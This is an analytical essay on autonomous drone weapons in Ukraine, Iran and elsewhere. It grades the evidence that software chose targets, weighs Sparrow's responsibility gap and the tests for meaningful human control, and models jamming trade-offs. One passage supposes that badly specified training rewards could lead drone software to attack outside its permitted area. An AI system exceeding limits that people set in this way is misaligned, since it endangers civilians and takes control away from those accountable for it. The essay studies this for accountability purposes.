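Fedorov told The New York Times that in recent months Ukrainian forces had tested drones that select targets independently. He said the tests took place in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. The targets were fuel stores and military equipment.

He is a better source than most because he had been defence minister until shortly before. The admission was also awkward for a country whose rules call for a person at the final stage. But he gave few details, and it is not known which drones Ukraine used, how many it sent, or whether anyone could watch and stop them. If operators could, the drones were operator-supervised weapons and the tests departed less from normal practice.

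Fedorov is also enthusiastic about autonomous weapons. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports that, in the same series of remarks, he predicted that the next stage of the war would bring systems that attack independently, and eventually battles between AI-controlled drones. Calling independent attacks the next stage fits with the idea that the Crimea flights were trials rather than routine operations.

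According to Rzeczpospolita, he said that no civilians had died in the tests. Meduza says only that no deaths have been reported, which is a weaker and probably safer claim. Ukraine can't send investigators to a fuel depot in Crimea. If its drones had no video link, it would have to rely on satellite images, other drones or people in the area, and Russia could give any casualty figure it chose. Like the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, fuel stores don't move and are easier to recognise than lorries, so a careful army would start with them.

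Ukraine may be doing something similar on a larger scale with the Hornet. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), citing the BBC, quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, as saying that Ukraine can send hundreds of them towards "a rough target area" over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". This sounds like a search for a target class, but it would also fit a drone that proposes targets for an operator to approve. Brown did not say whether an operator confirms each target over the satellite link before the drone dives. The Ukrainian officers who use Hornets say that a person does, or at least usually does.

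### American drones in Iran

The claim that the United States has used autonomous weapons in Iran is the hardest to trace. AFP wrote, in a report carried by Gulf News, that such weapons are not yet widely used, but that analysts had noted their deployment by Russia in Ukraine and in "US attacks in Iran". AFP did not name the analysts, the weapon or the attack.

The most likely candidate is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces first used it in combat at the start of the war, Defense News reported on 28 February in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). According to Good Morning America, US Central Command says LUCAS drones are designed to operate autonomously.

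The same report adds that "autonomous" can mean only that the drone needs no human involvement after someone has selected the target. The report attributes this usage to Pentagon policy, but Directive 3000.09 classifies such a weapon as semi-autonomous. If Central Command used the word in this looser sense, its statement is not evidence that LUCAS picks targets.

The limited information about the targets supports the same conclusion. A commentator named Velicovich told DefenseScoop that the drones had probably hit strategic sites in the first wave, such as factories that make Shaheds. This is an outsider's guess, but it is plausible for a long-range drone, and a related training drone has a range of around 500 miles. To hit a factory at that distance, a drone needs coordinates and a way to navigate to them, but it does not have to work out which building in the region is a factory.

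GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* reports that Central Command planned and carried out an initial wave of 900 strikes within 12 hours using LUCAS drones. Other weapons presumably made many of those strikes. Planned strikes normally have assigned targets, so the figure is not evidence that the drones chose their own. At a press briefing, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, mentioned "a lot of autonomous systems" and drones with "smart AI aspects", but he did not claim that any of them had chosen what to attack.

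At a hearing in March, members of Congress pressed Major General Steve Marks, who runs the military's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, on how LUCAS uses AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Senator Mike Rounds had just raised the concern that an enemy could cut the drone's radio control. Marks replied that he could answer only in a classified setting. He could have been protecting a secret search mode or secret details of how the drone resists jamming.

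AFP's analysts may also have had in mind software that proposes targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven sped up target selection and that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target before a strike order. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says the degree of human oversight in Iran is still unclear. These are serious concerns about decision-support systems, but they would not make LUCAS or any other weapon in the war autonomous.

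### Grading the cases

The table grades the public evidence that software picked a target no person had chosen or confirmed, not how likely the weapon is to have that capability or how much harm it did. "Strong" would require a flight record or an independent examination of the weapon that made the attack, and no case has either. "Moderate" means there is physical evidence of target-picking software linked to a known attack. "Weak" means there is a specific claim but no such evidence linked to the attack, and "very weak" means no one has publicly described how the software picked a target.

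| Case | What people set | What software is said to have picked | Best evidence | Main gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Not reported | Retreating soldiers and supply convoys | UN panel report; remnants of the drone | The panel's wording also allows for piloted drones; the maker denies it | Weak |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, about 2024 | A search area | "A couple of soldiers, one truck" | A drone maker's account of a later inspection | No footage; other weapons may have caused the damage | Weak |
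| V2U, since February 2025 | A route; target classes, if the Ukrainian account is right | No particular target reported | Ukrainian teardown of the drone | No documented attack in which it picked the target | Weak |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | A particular gas station and target classes | Probably a propane tank, which it did not reach | Target classes in readable code; no antenna or radio signals | Ukrainian investigators only; fatal drone's wreckage apparently not shown | Moderate |
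| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Apparently fuel stores and military equipment as target classes | Particular stores and pieces of equipment | Statement by a former defence minister | No details of the drones or of any supervision | Weak |
| Hornet, 2026 | A rough target area | Russian military targets, including supply vehicles | A Janes analyst's description | Units say an operator usually decides | Weak |
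| American attacks in Iran, 2026 | Probably fixed sites | Nothing specific | One sentence in a news agency report | No weapon, attack or analyst named | Very weak |

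## Is the machine a tool or a decision-maker?

Two Ukrainians gave opposite descriptions of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said that machines are "making decisions to strike", according to the Polish news site Interia's summary of the New York Times investigation. Vadym Kushnikov, the drone expert, called the drone a pre-programmed tool.

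Nothing in their published remarks suggests they disagree about what happened. Russian operators sent the drone to a gas station, and its software was meant to pick an object there, probably a propane tank. The dispute is over whether picking the tank would have been a machine-originated decision, meaning a decision to attack that arises in the machine, or just the last step in carrying out a decision people had already made.

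### The case for calling it a tool

On the tool view, the people who set the target class, the search area and the time have decided on the attack, and the weapon carries out their decision. For example, an officer fires a homing torpedo towards enemy ships and it turns towards one of them, but few people would say the torpedo decided to sink that ship. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) lists torpedoes and cruise missiles among the weapons that already had very limited autonomy in approaching their targets. Sparrow thinks such weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

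Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker The Fourth Law, compares AI weapons with fire and steel in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), saying that "in the end, it's the human that decides how to use that tool." This is easy to accept for his company's Lupynis drone, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres. But he also told NPR that such software can allow a drone "to choose a target autonomously". In that case, the human's decision to use the drone no longer determines what it hits.

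A better argument for the tool view is that the software does very little. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that a drone's computer compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly towards a match. The computer does not understand the situation as an operator would, and nothing in this process resembles wanting to destroy a propane tank.

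Human limits on target class, area and time aren't enough to make the weapon a tool. Suppose a commander orders a helicopter pilot to attack any military truck on one road before noon. The commander has set the same kinds of limits as for a drone, but the pilot still decides which truck to attack, and a court could try the pilot for knowingly attacking an ambulance. The tool view therefore depends on how the pilot differs from the software. The pilot knows why the trucks matter, can notice something the order didn't mention, and can refuse.

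### The case that no person decided

Opponents of the tool view point out that, as A News puts it, the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Someone who approves attacks on any truck in a square kilometre has adopted a policy rather than decided to attack the particular truck that the drone finds there. The law of war requires judgements about that truck, such as whether it is military and whether attacking it would do disproportionate harm to civilians nearby. A person who has never seen the truck can make those judgements only in general terms.

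Machine learning strengthens this argument. HotNews.ro's *„Peste câțiva ani, vom trăi într-un film Terminator”* explains that traditional drone software follows rules that a person wrote step by step, while a learning system derives its own rules from patterns in large amounts of data. Nobody can therefore foresee exactly what it will do. Kushnikov described the drone in both ways, as "pre-programmed" and as "trained in virtual reality". People presumably chose propane tanks as a target class, but they need not have written down what a propane tank looks like.

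A machine can be unpredictable without making decisions, just as a die can. Sparrow makes the same point when he writes that mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy.

The opposing view claims both that no person decided on the particular attack and that the machine did. The evidence for the first claim is much better, and one can be true without the other.

### Mines, Harpy and a drone that seeks people

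Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that anti-personnel mines count as autonomous weapons because a footstep is enough to set one off. Whoever lays a mine knows exactly where it will explode, but not when or under whom. Neither that person nor the mine's pressure switch chooses the victim.

Calling a weapon a tool doesn't show that a person decided on each death it causes. Sparrow thinks part of what is wrong with mines is that when an army uses them, no one takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed.

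In the same AFP report, Jean-Marc Rickli contrasts mines with AI drones, which can attack a target that was "not predetermined". But a mine's victim isn't predetermined either. The more important difference is that a drone searches for targets and may have several to compare, while a mine stays in place until someone sets it off. This makes the drone's choice more like a decision than anything a mine does, even if its software has no more understanding than a mine.

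Harpy dives on radars, and it may hardly matter that no human chooses which one. If several enemy air-defence radars are the only ones transmitting in the search area, the commander may have no reason to prefer one to another. The commander can then order Harpy to destroy any of them without leaving an important decision to the weapon, so it fits the description of a tool well. The description fits less well near an airport, where the same order may cover a radar that the commander would have spared.

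The tool view is hardest to defend for drones that seek people. In Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi describes a trial near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew for about ten minutes, covering 3 to 5 km, before they began to search. His account is second-hand, since he said he did not take part in the trial. If it is accurate, a soldier could have surrendered during those ten minutes. A commander may not care which of two radars a weapon hits, but the law requires distinguishing a soldier who is fighting from one who has given up. Nothing in Kokhanovskyi's description suggests that the software could do this.

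The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renews the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its title implies that the machines decide, but the case for a ban requires only that nobody has judged whether the particular person a weapon kills was a lawful target.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If nobody decided to kill someone, it may be unclear whom to blame for the death. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He writes that an army treats people like vermin when it kills them and no one answers for it.

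In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its targeting works perfectly, it knows the soldiers have surrendered, and it has its own reasons for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A human who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

The programmers would deserve blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

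The commander may seem a better candidate, because an officer who orders artillery fire remains responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for a choice the officer didn't control.

Blaming the machine itself makes sense only if people could punish it, and destroying a drone isn't punishment in Sparrow's sense. He thinks punishment requires real suffering, of a kind that would make people feel they had seriously wronged the machine if it later proved innocent.

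Sparrow compares future autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes choices that the commander doesn't control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. Sparrow expects the weapons to be in the same position, and concludes that using them would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow's argument does little to excuse the operators of the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. The drone may be far better at recognising objects than those weapons were, but nobody has found that it had aims of its own. The people who sent it to a gas station in a city are responsible for that choice, whichever tank the software would have picked.

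### Replies to Sparrow

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects as incoherent the idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but bears no moral responsibility for them. If the paper is right, a weapon that can't be responsible isn't really deciding, and the search for someone to blame should return to the people behind it.

Sparrow's best answer is to compare the machine to a child soldier, who seems to make decisions without being fully responsible for them. But a child has fears and wishes, and partly understands what killing is. No one has shown anything similar in a drone. The reply is therefore a good argument against calling today's drones decision-makers, but a weaker one against using the term for the machines Sparrow imagined.

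Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose a "blank check", by which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility in advance for what the robots do. Punishing that person is less unfair because they volunteered, but they have no more control over any particular attack than before. The arrangement might still protect civilians if courts enforced it, since a general who expected to stand trial would have a strong reason to reject a weapon that engineers had barely tested.

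Others think existing law could assign much of the responsibility. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* notes that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do harm, and recommends the legal theorist Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might apply to autonomous weapons. These doctrines seem most useful when someone has deliberately used a drone to commit a crime, and less obviously useful when a careful commander sends a well-tested drone and it kills a farmer anyway.

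Even then, the lack of a culprit may not be unique to drones. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which no one is justly to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave no one to blame. In the countryside example, about 36% of the trucks the software flagged were civilian. A commander who knew that figure could hardly call the next civilian driver's death an accident, because the decision to use the drone there made such a death likely.

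### Tracking and tracing

To explain "meaningful human control", *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Campaigners and diplomats had widely adopted the phrase, but policy-makers and engineers lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. The paper treats the weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and sets two necessary conditions for control.

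The tracking condition requires the weapon to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. This includes circumstances that didn't arise. If there had been children at the target, the system would have had to detect them, and to hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to do so.

A good hit rate doesn't prove that a weapon is tracking the right features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. Software that recognised army trucks by the mud on them could likewise have a good hit rate, but it would mistake a muddy farm truck for an army truck.

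Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. In one of the paper's examples, the programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Neither group meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though nobody meant to misuse it.

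The Patriot attack on the F-18 came close to this. The officer had the authority to order the launchers to ready but didn't realise that this would fire a missile. Someone in the batteries presumably knew that they were in automatic mode but didn't know what the officer was about to order.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with the critic Peter Asaro, who insists on a human decision close to the time of each attack. They also disagree with the scholar Roorda, who argues that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough. A commander can follow the procedures without understanding the weapon. Understanding it includes judging whether it could comply with the law where it would be used, whether an enemy might tamper with its software and whether the commander's staff could switch it off in time.

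During a war, a mine in a fenced and guarded field might satisfy both conditions if the army wants to stop anyone who enters. Once the war ends, the army no longer has a reason to kill whoever walks there, but the mine still works, so it fails the tracking condition.

A commander's control over Harpy depends on where the army uses it. In a desert where only enemy radars transmit, Harpy responds to the fact that matters most to the commander. In a city, a hospital next to the radar might give the commander a reason to hold fire, but Harpy's radar seeker can't detect it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that changing the surroundings can restore control, for example by giving self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists their own lanes. Limiting a weapon to a road closed to civilians does the same.

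Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone met the tracking condition depends on what the Russians wanted. If they wanted to spare bystanders, it failed, since nothing in the published findings suggests that it could take account of people beside a tank. If they didn't care about bystanders, software that ignored them was responding to their reasons. The paper accepts that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law may be fully in control of it, and guilty for that reason. The collision with the wall was a failure of control either way, because it served nobody's purpose.

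One could object that the relevant reasons are those in the law of war, whatever the operators wanted. The drone would then fail even if the operators were callous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about whose reasons count. Their conditions are more useful for finding out who was in control than for judging whether an attack was right.

There isn't enough information to apply the tracing condition to the quadcopters near Bakhmut. Kokhanovskyi didn't name the unit that flew them, and Lrytas reports that Ukraine's defence ministry didn't answer questions about the trial.

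### How much of the choice people leave open

The two conditions don't show how much of the choice people left to the software. Counting it in bits, the units engineers use to measure information, gives a rough illustration. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. If a person's settings permit only one object, they leave 0 bits open. Sixteen equally likely objects leave 4 bits, because halving sixteen four times gives one. In general, n equally likely objects leave log₂ n bits.

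| What people permit the weapon to attack | Equally likely objects | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|
| One truck that an operator has marked | 1 | 0 bits |
| Either of two propane tanks at a gas station | 2 | 1 bit |
| Any tank in a formation of ten | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Any of the sixteen tanks in the wider area | 16 | 4 bits |

The same arithmetic can divide a choice between people and software. Suppose a district contains 4,096 vehicles, so choosing one takes 12 bits. A commander permits attacks only on the district's 256 trucks, and only within an area that contains 16 of them. Those two limits settle 8 of the 12 bits and the software settles the other 4, so by this measure people made most of the choice.

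In practice, objects are rarely equally likely to be hit. If each has a probability p of being hit, the choice left open is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. For example, one of the sixteen trucks might be parked where the drone enters the area and have a 90% chance of being hit, while the others share the remaining 10% equally. The choice left open then falls from 4 bits to about 0.9.

The measure does not account for how much the choice matters. A choice between an army truck and an ambulance is only 1 bit, while a choice among sixteen empty enemy tanks is 4. It also covers only which object the weapon attacks, not whether it should attack at all. After Lipa marked the building, 0 bits of target choice remained, but the Russian drone team might have left before the Bumblebee arrived.

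A high figure also does not mean that a machine made the choice. If sixteen people are equally likely to be the first to step on a mine, the person who laid it has left 4 bits undetermined, and the mine determines none of them. The figure also depends on what each person knows. An engineer who knew every truck's position and the rule for choosing among them might be able to predict the drone's target with certainty. The figure would then be 0 bits for the engineer and 4 for the commander.

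### Attacks outside the limits

The calculation also assumes that the weapon attacks only what people have permitted, but "permitted" is ambiguous. A civilian truck that scores above the matching threshold is within the software's limits but is not a target the commander meant to allow. If the drone hits the truck, no part has failed and the software has not overridden an instruction. Someone chose a threshold at which such errors would happen, and someone else chose to use the drone where there were civilian trucks. The error therefore results from human decisions, though nobody wanted it.

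Attacks outside the software's own limits need a different explanation. One expert quoted by UNN says a drone flying 200 km by itself could suffer a system error, act contrary to its purpose, and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

Suppose an autonomous drone leaves its search area and attacks a bus. Although no human setting allowed the attack, it could be a malfunction rather than a decision by the machine. For example, a navigation error of 3 km could cause the software to apply its limits to the wrong place. The software does something more like deciding when it works properly, because it then compares several objects and picks one.

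To show that an attack outside the limits was a decision, an investigator would need evidence that the software had the right boundary and position and crossed the boundary anyway in pursuit of a goal. Sparrow's imagined bomber is a clear case only because he stipulates that there was no error. For a real drone, engineers could replay the recorded sensor data through a copy of the software. If the copy no longer attacked once they corrected the position, the cause was a malfunction. If the copy kept leaving the area in many different simulated scenes whenever a target was just outside, the software would have learned that behaviour.

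Training could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. If developers train a drone in a simulator that gives a large reward for each hit and only a small penalty for leaving the area, the software may learn to leave the area to get more hits. Every drone with that software would tend to do the same, and replacing a faulty sensor wouldn't fix it. An attack outside the area is closer to a decision made by the machine than picking one truck from a permitted set, because the people in charge had ruled it out. It would still fall well short of what Sparrow means by autonomy, because the software would be pursuing a goal that its developers had specified badly. They would be to blame if ordinary testing would have revealed the problem.

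None of the reported attacks is known to have happened this way. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reached the gas station its operators had chosen. There is no evidence that any of the quadcopters that went missing near Bakhmut attacked something outside its area, though nobody can rule it out.

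## Why armed forces remove or keep the human choice

The people who limit what a drone can choose are mostly officers and ministers with practical problems to solve. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and jammers keep cutting the links between pilots and drones. The officials and manufacturers CSIS interviewed wanted unmanned systems to replace soldiers in direct combat. They wanted as much autonomy as would help in battle, but still expected people to decide on each engagement. Jamming, a shortage of operators and very fast attacks make that harder, and push the last human choice earlier, towards the launch.

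### Jammed links

War Room (2025), a publication of the US Army War College, describes how jamming changed the drones in Ukraine. Both sides first turned to fibre-optic cables, which carry the pilot's signals without radio. As each side worked on ways to disrupt the cables, attention moved to software that can find and strike targets with little human help.

An invented example shows how much an army gains at each step. Suppose it sends 100 drones to attack military trucks. Jamming cuts the link to 60 of them, and attacks succeed 70% of the time when the link holds. If a pilot has to steer each drone until impact, only 40 stay under control and 28 hit.

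Terminal guidance needs the link only until the operator has marked a truck, so it helps only when the link fails after that. Suppose that of 100 drones, 10 lose the link on the way and 50 lose it in the last kilometre, after the operator has marked the target. Then 90 drones have a marked truck. If the software steers as well as a pilot, who hits 70% of the time, 63 of them hit. Terminal guidance therefore recovers 35 of the 42 hits lost to jamming, without letting the software choose a target.

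A drone that picks its own truck needs no link, so all 100 can attack. But if each one searches an area like the countryside in the earlier example, with 4 military trucks and 40 civilian ones, about 36% of the software's flags will be wrong. If each drone attacks the first truck it flags, about 45 will hit a military truck and 25 a civilian one.

| How the drones attack | Military trucks hit, jammers mostly near the target | Military trucks hit, jammers along the whole route |
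|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand until impact | 28 | 28 |
| Operator marks a truck, software completes the attack | 63 | 28 |
| Software picks a truck in the countryside | 45, plus 25 civilian trucks | 45, plus 25 civilian trucks |
| Software picks a truck on a road closed to civilians | 70 | 70 |

Machine selection produces more hits than terminal guidance only when the share of the software's picks that are correct is greater than the share of drones that keep their link until an operator marks a target. With jammers mostly near the target, 90% of drones keep their link that long, and the software would be right that often in few areas with civilian traffic. Even on the closed road, the army gains only 7 hits from machine selection. The case for it becomes strong when jamming is so deep that most drones lose contact before anyone can mark a target.

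The example assumes that operators always mark the right truck and that guided drones are as accurate as piloted ones. If only 60% of guided attacks hit, there would still be 54 hits, nearly twice as many as without guidance.

Armed forces can also keep a human operator by connecting each drone to its pilot with a cable. If the cable broke on 15 of every 100 flights, about 60 of the 100 drones would hit, and the pilot could abort until impact. But the cable's length limits the drone's range, and every drone still needs its own pilot.

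Ukraine has been expanding its use of terminal guidance. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. In tests that month, each drone had to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said a person decides to use the technology. The starting number isn't given, so the increase doesn't show how common guided strikes are, but it does show that the ministry is buying and testing this kind of autonomy.

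### Too few operators

Machine selection could also save operators' time, but software that only navigates can save most of that time too. If an attack takes a pilot 20 minutes, one pilot can make three an hour. If the drone flies to the area by itself and the operator spends two minutes finding and marking a truck, one operator can handle 30 drones an hour.

This works only if the drones arrive one after another. If all 30 arrive within the same two minutes, the army needs 30 operators or has to let the software choose. The shortage of operators is therefore a stronger reason to let software choose targets in mass attacks than in a series of single ones.

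Guided drones already take little training to use, and Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, wants to make them even easier. He told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *The Fourth Law*, that a fully autonomous drone "will be like a grenade", usable by any soldier with basic skills. But a soldier who launches such a drone may never see what it hits, whereas soldiers can usually see roughly where a grenade will land.

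Drone operators are also targets. RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* reported in July 2025 that Russia had formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wanted operators to be able to fly a front-line drone from any city in the country. That would make them safer and keep a human choosing the target, but it would require a longer link between operator and drone.

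The owner of a communications network can cut such a link without a jammer. Fedorov later persuaded Elon Musk to switch off Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026). Losing the terminals gave Russia another reason to want drones that need no link, though nobody has shown that the loss led to the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia.

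It is not always clear how much of the operator's work a drone does. Soldiers of the Khartia Brigade told Channel 24 in March 2026 that their Bumblebees can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. "Without a pilot" could mean that the drone flies only the final dive by itself, after someone has marked a target, which is how Lipa used his.

### Attacks too fast to answer

Azhnyuk told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI decisions to attack and Ukraine refused to use them to defend itself. He said Russian systems could decide in microseconds, while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days".

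The comparison exaggerates how much time a drone saves by choosing its own target. If a person takes ten seconds to choose a parked truck, automating that choice saves at most ten seconds, and the drone still has to fly there. The hours and days presumably go into gathering intelligence and getting approval, and software can speed up much of that work without choosing the target.

Azhnyuk's argument is stronger for defence. The operator in the missile example had 8.5 seconds, and several missiles at once could use up all of that time. But against slower targets, Ukraine has kept a person involved. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* puts interceptor drones' share of aerial kills at nearly 30%, with success rates "as high as" 95% when AI assists. The 95% is a best case, but the interceptors are evidently still useful under the rule that a person must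 confirm the target.

Fear of the enemy's drones can lead armed forces to let machines choose targets even when the decision doesn't have to be made in seconds. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". A government that expects its enemy to let machines choose may start testing such machines itself, if only to avoid being unprepared.

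### What keeps a person in the choice

Recognition errors are a military problem as well as a danger to civilians, because they waste drones. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, according to CSIS. A drone is wasted if it attacks one of these decoys or hits a farmer's truck instead of an ammunition truck.

Drones that choose targets separately may waste attacks by picking the same one. Suppose four drones find four trucks and every drone hits what it attacks. If all four attack the nearest truck, they may destroy only one. If each picks at random, they will destroy 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 2.7 trucks, on average. An operator who assigns each drone a different truck destroys all four. The drones could divide the trucks among themselves by radio, but jamming may cut those links as well. As of early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms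 in Ukraine.

Friendly fire is a risk even when the software recognises vehicles perfectly. If both armies use the same model of tank, and a search area contains ten enemy tanks and two friendly ones, a drone that picks a tank at random has a one-in-six chance of choosing a friendly one. Commanders can keep their own tanks out of the area, but then they must plan the army's movements around its drones.

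In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former US Army Ranger Ramos (2026) concludes from his own mistake that machines should inform decisions to fire but never make them. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters at one location. He authorised his men to fire, but it was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

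The story could also support the opposite conclusion, since Ramos had air support, good communications and elite troops, and still got it wrong. He concedes that software comparing the reports might have caught the contradiction. His argument for human judgement is about close combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context to infer which. Ramos doesn't think more data or computing power will let software do the same. His argument is convincing for today's drones, which match images to examples, but he offers less support for extending it to all future software.

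Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. Officers who expect to answer for a strike have a reason to avoid a weapon whose choices they can't explain. But blame can also weaken the human check. Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the software. If an operator overrules it and people die, investigators will ask why, whereas an operator who agreed with it can point to its recommendation.

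Commanders also need to know what their weapons will do to plan the rest of an operation. If a drone burns a truck on the only bridge into a town, it may stop the supplies but also block the army's own advance. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) reports that critics consider some autonomous weapons too unpredictable for general use, whatever care commanders take. Their objection is to general use, and a weapon's reliability can depend on where it is used. In the truck example, the same software was never wrong on the closed road but was wrong 74% of the time at the edge of a town.

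Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement instead of focusing narrowly on what an operator can do after activation. This definition would suit a commander who knows the weapon and the area well and makes the last human choice at launch, but it would also make a bad choice of area harder to excuse.

### Where machine selection should come first

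Armed forces gain most from letting the machine select targets when drones lose contact with their operators early or defenders have only seconds to react. The risk is lowest where nearly everything that fits the target profile is a lawful target. Machine selection should therefore appear first at sea and in the air, then against distinctive or fixed objects in areas with few civilians that are heavily jammed or far behind the front, and last against people in towns.

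| Target and place | Why early or late | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles approaching a warship | Seconds to respond, usually few civilians nearby | Phalanx, since 1980 |
| Air-defence radars | A distinctive signal | Harpy, since the early 1990s |
| Armoured vehicles in an assigned area | Distinctive shape, but friendly tanks may look the same | Brimstone can do this; how crews in Ukraine used it is unclear |
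| Fuel stores and equipment far behind the front | Fixed or distinctive, with links hard to maintain | Ukrainian tests in Crimea |
| Attack drones in the air | Little clutter, sometimes many at once | Ukrainian rules still require a person |
| Trucks on roads that civilians use | Easily confused with civilian trucks | Hornets attack them, but an operator usually decides |
| People in towns | Hard to identify, many civilians | No confirmed use |

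The British-supplied Brimstone missile looks for vehicles after launch. Justin Bronk of RUSI says in The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that it can "go and find and kill tanks" or other vehicles in a grid its operators assign. If the operators already know of a particular tank there, the Pentagon might call the missile semi-autonomous, as it does some other "fire and forget" missiles.

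The order fits the older weapons well, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the same order could have arisen even if no commander had ever held back. Engineers could build a receiver for radar signals decades before they could build a small computer that recognises trucks.

The newer cases test the expected order better, and they fit it less well. The Molniya that exploded in Zaporizhzhia was probably looking for a fixed, distinctive object, as expected, but it was in a city. The order assumes that the attacker wants to avoid killing civilians. An army that cares little about civilian lives has less reason to wait until its software is reliable, and can start wherever the objects are easy to recognise.

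If Kokhanovskyi's account of the quadcopters near Bakhmut is true, Ukraine also tried letting machines choose soldiers as targets before it routinely let them choose airborne drones. But he described a single trial, on a front line that most civilians had presumably left.

Interceptors have been late to adopt machine target selection for a different reason. The sky is well suited to it, but the confirmation rule still requires a human to approve the target. That rule will probably come under the most pressure in air defence if Russia sends faster drones or larger groups.

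On land, armed forces may next let software choose which vehicles to attack in the "kill zone", the strip along the front where drones make any movement deadly. Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld* gives its width as 10 to 30 km, and up to 50 km in places. As civilians leave, the software will pick fewer civilian trucks. But soldiers from both sides still move through the zone, including some who are wounded or trying to surrender.

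Technical limits alone won't keep machines from selecting people as targets. CSIS describes software from the Ukrainian company ZIR that recognises infantry as well as trucks, tanks and civilian cars.

### Fedorov and the generals

Fedorov, who became Ukraine's defence minister in January 2026 without having served in the military, made the most prominent case for autonomous weapons. In an interview for Kramer's *Enter the killer robots*, a New York Times profile, he called them "the new nuclear weapons" and said countries that had them would be protected.

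That comparison is flawed because few countries can build nuclear weapons, while the kind of computer found in the Molniyas sells for as little as $249, according to Hindustan Times. If both sides can afford autonomous drones, owning them may not deter anyone.

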